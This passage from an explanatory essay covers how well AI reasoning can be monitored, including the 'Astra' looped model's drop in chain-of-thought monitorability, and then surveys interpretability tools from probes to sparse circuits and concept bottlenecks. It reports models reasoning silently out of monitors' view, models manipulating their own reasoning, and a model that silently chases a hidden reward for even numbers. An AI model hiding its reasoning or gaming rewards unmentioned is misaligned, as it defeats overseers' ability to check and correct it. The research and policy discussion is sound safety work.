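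OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model uses loops. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, couldn't do much in a single pass, so Hashim takes the reply as evidence that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. In the 1,000-step example, doubling the depth cuts the number of passes from ten to five, so some intermediate results still appear in the text.

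The comparison with GPT-4 may understate how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor. Sheffield, Greenblatt and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If the previous model had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's, Astra is three times as deep as its predecessor. That increase would be large by the standards of ordinary Transformers but tiny by those of Coconut. Outsiders can't check these ratios because OpenAI has not published the depth of any of the three models.

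Some of the critics worried less about the size of the change than about the precedent. They thought no company should give up any ability to monitor its models for the sake of performance, because competitors would then feel free to give up more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has himself warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. He also co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues.

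OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its tests under ordinary conditions, where nobody tries to change what the model reveals, a monitor reads the chain of thought, and the score depends on how much of the relevant behaviour it catches. Astra's traces revealed less than Sol's. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning. When Astra reasoned for long enough, a monitor still learned enough, and on some tests the scores stayed almost perfect or close to Sol's.

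Shorter reasoning may not explain all of Astra's drop in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol. A full-context monitor sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning. If Astra scores lower even when it writes as much as Sol, its text must be less informative too.

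According to the card, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that some of OpenAI's evidence for better behaviour comes from monitoring the same chains of thought that have become less informative. A real improvement can look larger than it is if the monitor has also become weaker. For example, suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 90, while Astra misbehaved in 60 and the monitor flagged 45. Flags would have fallen by half, but misbehaviour by only 40%.

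The UK's AI Security Institute measured how much mathematics Astra can do without written reasoning. It used a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the hardest problems the model can manage. Astra's was about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes given in the commentary as the expected range for a model of its general ability. The institute warned that it had little time for the tests and that the figure may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

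### Was it the loops?

Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 position paper, was working at OpenAI when it released Astra. He attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* also attributes a large part of the fall to greater ability, but argues that the drop is too big to fit the earlier trend. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear and the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

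If loops let Astra solve harder problems in a single pass, the improvement could be described as a gain in ability or as an effect of the architecture. These explanations are hard to separate because extra depth is one way of making a model more intelligent. To tell them apart, researchers would need to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare how much each can do without writing out its reasoning.

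Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the system card, admits that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He names three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they can no longer keep the reasoning fully separate from the text they grade.
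- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

Architecture is not one of the listed causes. The third cause is the most troubling because it comes from the main way developers improve their models, and a ban on loops would not affect it.

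### Better prediction, more silent reasoning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens to which the model assigned probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

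Lower perplexity might bring more silent reasoning because people leave most of their working out of what they write. A textbook may print "83 × 97 = 8,051" with no steps, and a model that can multiply within a single pass will give the correct answer a higher probability than one that can't. Learning to predict human text therefore includes learning to do some of the thinking that people left out.

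OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026 with Pachocki as a co-author, studied this link and several others. As proxies for monitorability, it used what a model can do without a chain of thought and controllability, the ability to shape the chain of thought on request. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without text, as were models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability.

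The last finding complicates the company's March result, in which reinforcement learning made one small model less controllable. Evidently this kind of training can raise or lower controllability. The finding about architecture is relevant to the September dispute because it confirms that a change of architecture can increase silent reasoning, but it doesn't establish that loops made Astra harder to monitor.

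OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies. They measure a model's capabilities, but a monitor's success depends on how the model actually behaves. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can restyle its reasoning may never do so unless asked. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. This prediction is more believable because OpenAI has relied on this kind of monitoring more than on any other kind.

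*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects evidence that a model's perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with what its finished version can do without written reasoning. The post adds that architectural changes such as looping can raise this ability further. It asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in its own models, as OpenAI has done.

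The correlation is weaker evidence about causes than the title suggests. Newer models have lower perplexity, but they are also larger and have had more of every other kind of training, so many measures of ability would rise together. Being able to do more without writing also doesn't always mean a model leaves less to read. If the tasks it can do silently grow from those that take a person five minutes to those that take ten, but people start giving it tasks that take a week instead of a day, it still has to write a great deal. Only the tasks between five and ten minutes lose their written traces, because they used to require writing and no longer do.

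The AI Security Institute's measurements are consistent with OpenAI's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### What readable reasoning costs

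The commercial argument for silent reasoning is that writing out words is slow and expensive. Looping doesn't reduce the arithmetic in the 1,000-step example, since ten passes through 100 layers and five passes through 200 both come to 1,000 layers of work. But the looped model stores only 100 layers, so it needs less memory than a model with 200 separate layers, and it can write fewer tokens. Hashim says the benefit is more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

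The argument for readability is that developers can regain it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power. It also found that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning, so a company that accepts less readable reasoning has no equally good replacement for what it gives up.

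But the company pays for the extra computing every time somebody uses the model, while much of the benefit goes to other people. This puts it at a cost disadvantage to developers that don't pay, which is why critics of Astra want a norm that binds everyone. Pachocki hopes to make chains of thought easier to monitor again and to train monitors with direct access to the network's activations. He expects confidence in monitoring to limit progress more and more.

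Architecture can also push reasoning into the text. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to stop at an earlier layer whenever it has done enough to choose the next token. If a 100-layer model typically stopped at layer 50, the 1,000-step task would take 20 passes instead of ten, with more of the intermediate results in the text. Developers could add this to an existing model after pretraining, and preliminary tests found little loss of ability. However, the model learns when to stop and can still use all its layers for a difficult token, so the method reduces how much silent reasoning it usually does but not the maximum it can do.

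### What developers have to report

A buyer or a regulator can't see how many times a model runs its layers, so any rule about depth relies on developers to disclose it. Constantin writes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report the monitorability results that the 2025 position paper called for to the AI Office, which oversees such models. The code is voluntary, and developers that sign it send the office a safety and security report on each of their most capable models. Unlike readers of a system card, the office can ask for details that a company would not want its competitors to see.

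The results in a filing about monitorability depend on which tests the developer chose and how hard it looked. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report depth as well, because depth follows from the model's design and leaves less room for choice. They suggest that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public architecture, calculating both the same way. Pachocki's statement about Astra came close to this, but he used GPT-4 as the reference, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture.

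The measure still needs work, because a regulator could not tell from a high figure alone whether it mattered. Sheffield and colleagues found that two recent open models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have much more depth per layer than others. They regard Kimi's figure as a reason for some concern, but attribute DeepSeek's to a flaw in their own definition, which gives full weight to long chains of very small calculations that probably contribute little to reasoning.

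## Can rule-like structure be found or built inside the network?

Serial depth limits how much a model can compute between words, but knowing the depth isn't enough to determine what the model computes there. To find out, researchers either look for structure in a trained network or train a network to have readable parts. Grammar was one of the first structures they looked for, because linguists had already described it.

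### A parse tree measured in distances

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The dog that chased the cats barked", "barked" is one link from "dog", although four words separate them. "Barked" is three links from its neighbour "cats", because the path runs through "dog" and "chased".

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tested whether a network's activations contain such trees. Their structural probe multiplies each word's vector h by a matrix B and then measures squared distances. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) gives the formula:

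d(i, j) = ‖B hᵢ − B hⱼ‖²

Training uses sentences that already have parse trees. It adjusts B, a single matrix shared by all sentences, until these distances match the number of links between words in each tree as closely as possible. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains that a standard algorithm can then rebuild a tree from the predicted distances.

The vectors used earlier to illustrate Smolensky's problem happen to fit the tree without any matrix. With Ann = (1, 0), Bo = (0, 1) and loves = (1, 1), the squared distance from either name to the verb is 1, and the squared distance between the names is 2. These distances match the number of links between the words in the tree, where both names depend on the verb. But "Bo loves Ann" gives the same three distances, so the probe recovers which words are linked but not who loves whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large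 language models* (2024) criticizes the method in general because distances alone don't capture the type and direction of a grammatical relation.

The probe recovered roughly four-fifths of the links from BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and about three-fifths from a network with random weights, which had learned no grammar. The method is still in use, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits a separate probe to every layer.

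### Did the probe find the tree or learn it?

A probe is a trained model too, so it may have learned the task from its own examples. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "barked" always a 3. The network can't have encoded labels that somebody invented afterwards, so any success comes from the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the resulting measure:

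selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy. One also learns the arbitrary labels with 92% accuracy, so its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is only 5 points, and we can learn little about the network from its success. The other reaches 71% on the arbitrary labels, which gives it a selectivity of 26 points. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective on parts of speech than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

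*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. A probe could be bad at memorising and still learn grammar on its own instead of finding it in the network.

Experimenters can design controls to test more specific explanations for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of thought would help a model answer directly. States from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing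 and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by about 0.28 on average in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and by about 0.26 in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Even a highly selective probe may be reading information that the model ignores, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to alter it and see whether the output changes. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network trained on the board game Othello. Their probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that the probes read a black tile as white, the network's moves fit the altered board better.

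### Steps that look like rules

Interventions have also uncovered rule-like steps in much larger models. In 2025 Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, completes patterns of the form A-B-A. Some attention heads in early layers detect which words are the same, heads in the middle layers predict the next symbol in the abstract pattern, and later heads retrieve the word that symbol stands for. This is close to the processing that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network would need, but the study covered only a few kinds of puzzle.

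Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, also asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. Haiku had evidently combined two facts without writing down the first, that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the mechanism.

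### A log of beliefs and goals

A list of active features is not a readable line of thought, because it doesn't show how the concepts combine. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that when the features for killing and for people are both active, the thought behind them might be to kill people or to spare them. Recovering a whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents some group being refused loans may believe that this happens or may be trying to make it happen. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to recover propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence, each directed at a complete proposition.

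His practical aim, which he calls thought logging, is for a second system to examine the network and keep a running list of its attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Later versions might add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

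The philosopher David Lewis posed this problem in 1974, when he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but developers can record every activation in a network. They still lack an agreed theory of which states count as which beliefs. Most theories appeal to what a state carries information about, to how the system uses it, or to both. Roughly, researchers study the information by probing and the use by intervening.

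Chalmers's programme doesn't require a language of thought. It doesn't require a mind either, since even a thermostat has something like a goal. But he sees serious difficulties with each existing method:

- Most probes need a researcher to name the proposition in advance and to know when it is true. This is easy for a tile on an Othello board and hard for a plan that nobody anticipated.
- Researchers have edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave matching travel advice. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce the Eiffel Tower, so the edit hadn't changed one stable belief.
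- Sparse autoencoders break activations into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and can turn up features nobody expected. One for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, of which just under half seemed interpretable. But they mostly represent concepts, and it isn't obvious that they capture goals or probabilities.

A complete log would also be infinite, since anyone who believes P arguably believes "P or Q" for every Q. Chalmers would log only active or important attitudes. He also allows that some of a system's thoughts may have no English equivalent and need a new notation.

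Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on combining concepts in 2024. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match names with countries, producing statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The third probe works because the vectors for paired concepts share values in one part of the activation space. The network has therefore learned a solution to the binding problem, which Smolensky solved by design, but the probes still detect only the kinds of statement that researchers chose beforehand.

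### Turning activations into sentences

Newer methods can produce sentences without a fixed list of propositions. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on simple tasks, such as judging from the activations for a film review whether the review was positive, then tested them on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracles identified a secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, and a secret instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

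Despite these gains, the oracle was wrong about the word in four out of five cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian might say yes because that sounds plausible.

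Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first reads an activation vector h and writes a description. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector, giving ĥ. In simplified form,

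reward for the description = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The first model describes a vector in text, the second reconstructs the vector from that description, and the first receives more reward the closer the reconstruction is. The team began by training both models on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise some runs produced garbled text that the second model could still decode. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

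The descriptions have some causal connection to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", a description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making related changes such as "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors and pushed the model's activations along the difference. This steering succeeded only about half the time, and the new rhyme was usually "mouse" or "house".

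A second experiment makes it less plausible that this edit worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit contained no number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

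The same descriptions contain many invented claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. One AI judge answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, using only the description. Another checked each claim in the description against that text.

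| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

In one case the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the text was about somebody's real name, but the names it contained were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last column overstates the problem in one respect, because a true claim about the model's own thinking would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention it. But such claims are hard to check, and so many of the checkable claims are invented that there is little reason to trust any single uncheckable one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur at several points in the text.

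Invented details survive because the reward depends on rebuilding the vector, and a false name can still lead the second model to build a vector for a personal name. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the right description against two kinds of alternatives. It won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself in which one to four claims were false. Guessing would give 50%.

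Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by having an AI judge reward true ones near the end of training. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's output. For example, Qwen3-8B guessed an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay.

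Their hint test was less encouraging. A black square marked a wrong option on each question, and an AI judge had to decide from a description whether the square had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Neither longer training nor the improved method raised the score much, possibly because the activations don't contain this information. A hint can influence a network even if the network doesn't represent that it would otherwise have chosen differently. If so, the loan applicant couldn't learn from even a perfect translation whether her postcode had decided her case.

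### Networks with readable parts

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by choosing the form of the computation before training. In a concept bottleneck, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, the network first scores named concepts and then computes its output from those scores. Transformer Programs, which Dan Friedman and colleagues introduced in 2023, restrict each attention head to simple discrete rules. Software can convert the trained network into a Python program, but the method has worked only on small tasks such as sorting a list.

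In 2021 Eric Drexler proposed "quasilinguistic" representations that would keep the structure of sentences and replace the words with vectors. A statement would be a graph, and each part could carry far more information than an English word. A reader could see how the parts connect but would still need a way to interpret the vectors. Drexler's report included no trained system to test.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code without imposing a list of concepts or rules. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

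One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and people can follow all of it. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening token. With simplified values, they behave like this:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| (" | 1 | +1 |
| (' | 1 | −1 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 |

Ten layers later, an attention head attends to the token where the detector is on and copies that token's quote type to the end of the text. The model then writes a double quotation mark if the copied value is positive and a single one if it is negative. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but performance fell sharply when they removed only the circuit.

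A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold, rather than counting how deeply the lists are nested. If the threshold were 0.1, two open brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2, and the model would close both. After 40 tokens the average would be 0.05, and the model would wrongly close only one. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit and then observed it, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

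### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, but their circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They analysed three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

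Sparse models might still help explain ordinary ones. The team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and transferred the change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other quotation mark. The result is promising, but the ordinary model had only four layers.

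*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This strengthens the case for using sparsity to get readable parts, but one of the paper's main test models was the small coding model from OpenAI's study, so the limit on scale remains.

### A bottleneck with 33,000 concepts

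Concept bottlenecks have scaled much further. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built one into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Steerling's score for a possible next word y is then a sum:

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

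Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "goal" is 2.2, made up of 2.0 from football, −0.3 from law and a remainder of 0.5. Removing football from the sum lowers the score to 0.2. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept by changing its contribution, without retraining the model.

The bottleneck seems to reduce capability only modestly. Steerling comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models differ from Steerling in many other ways, so a better test is the company's series of smaller models trained with and without the bottleneck. The bottleneck reduced their performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. Larger models also relied more on the concepts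 and less on the remainder. These results are encouraging, but they come from a company with a stake in the method, and Steerling's eight billion parameters are still few compared with the leading models.

Steerling's readable part is much narrower than a sparse circuit. The bottleneck sits between the main network and the final choice of words, and an ordinary Transformer computes everything that enters it. If the model multiplied 83 by 97, the bottleneck might show that the concept "arithmetic" contributed to the choice of 8,051, but not how the network calculated it. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

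### What a concept's name can leave out

A human label may be accurate most of the time and still omit something important. "Nesting depth" is a natural name for the signal in the bracket circuit and predicts the right behaviour on short lists, but only the averaging explains why the model fails on long ones. Madsen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. The sum would give the concept's effect on the output correctly, but the user would misunderstand what caused that effect.

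The bracket circuit also suggests that good evidence for an explanation is that it correctly predicts what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, preferably including a mistake that nobody would expect. Explanations in plain English need a further test, in which researchers change one claim to make it false and see whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the original claim did not help explain the model's behaviour.

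For a model like Steerling, one could delete the remainder and everything without a human label, then measure performance on hard reasoning problems. If accuracy held up, the named concepts would be enough to solve those problems. If the model stayed on topic but could no longer solve them, its reasoning would depend on something unnamed. Average performance on ordinary text can't settle this, because most words are easy to predict from the topic.

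It is harder to show that no human explanation exists. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", but a failed search for an explanation could also mean that the tools were poor. The size of the explanation is a more useful guide than a failed search. Adding connections can make their circuits as accurate as anyone likes. If the explanation of a hard task keeps growing until it is nearly as large as the network, people will have an exact description of the computation but won't be able to read it.
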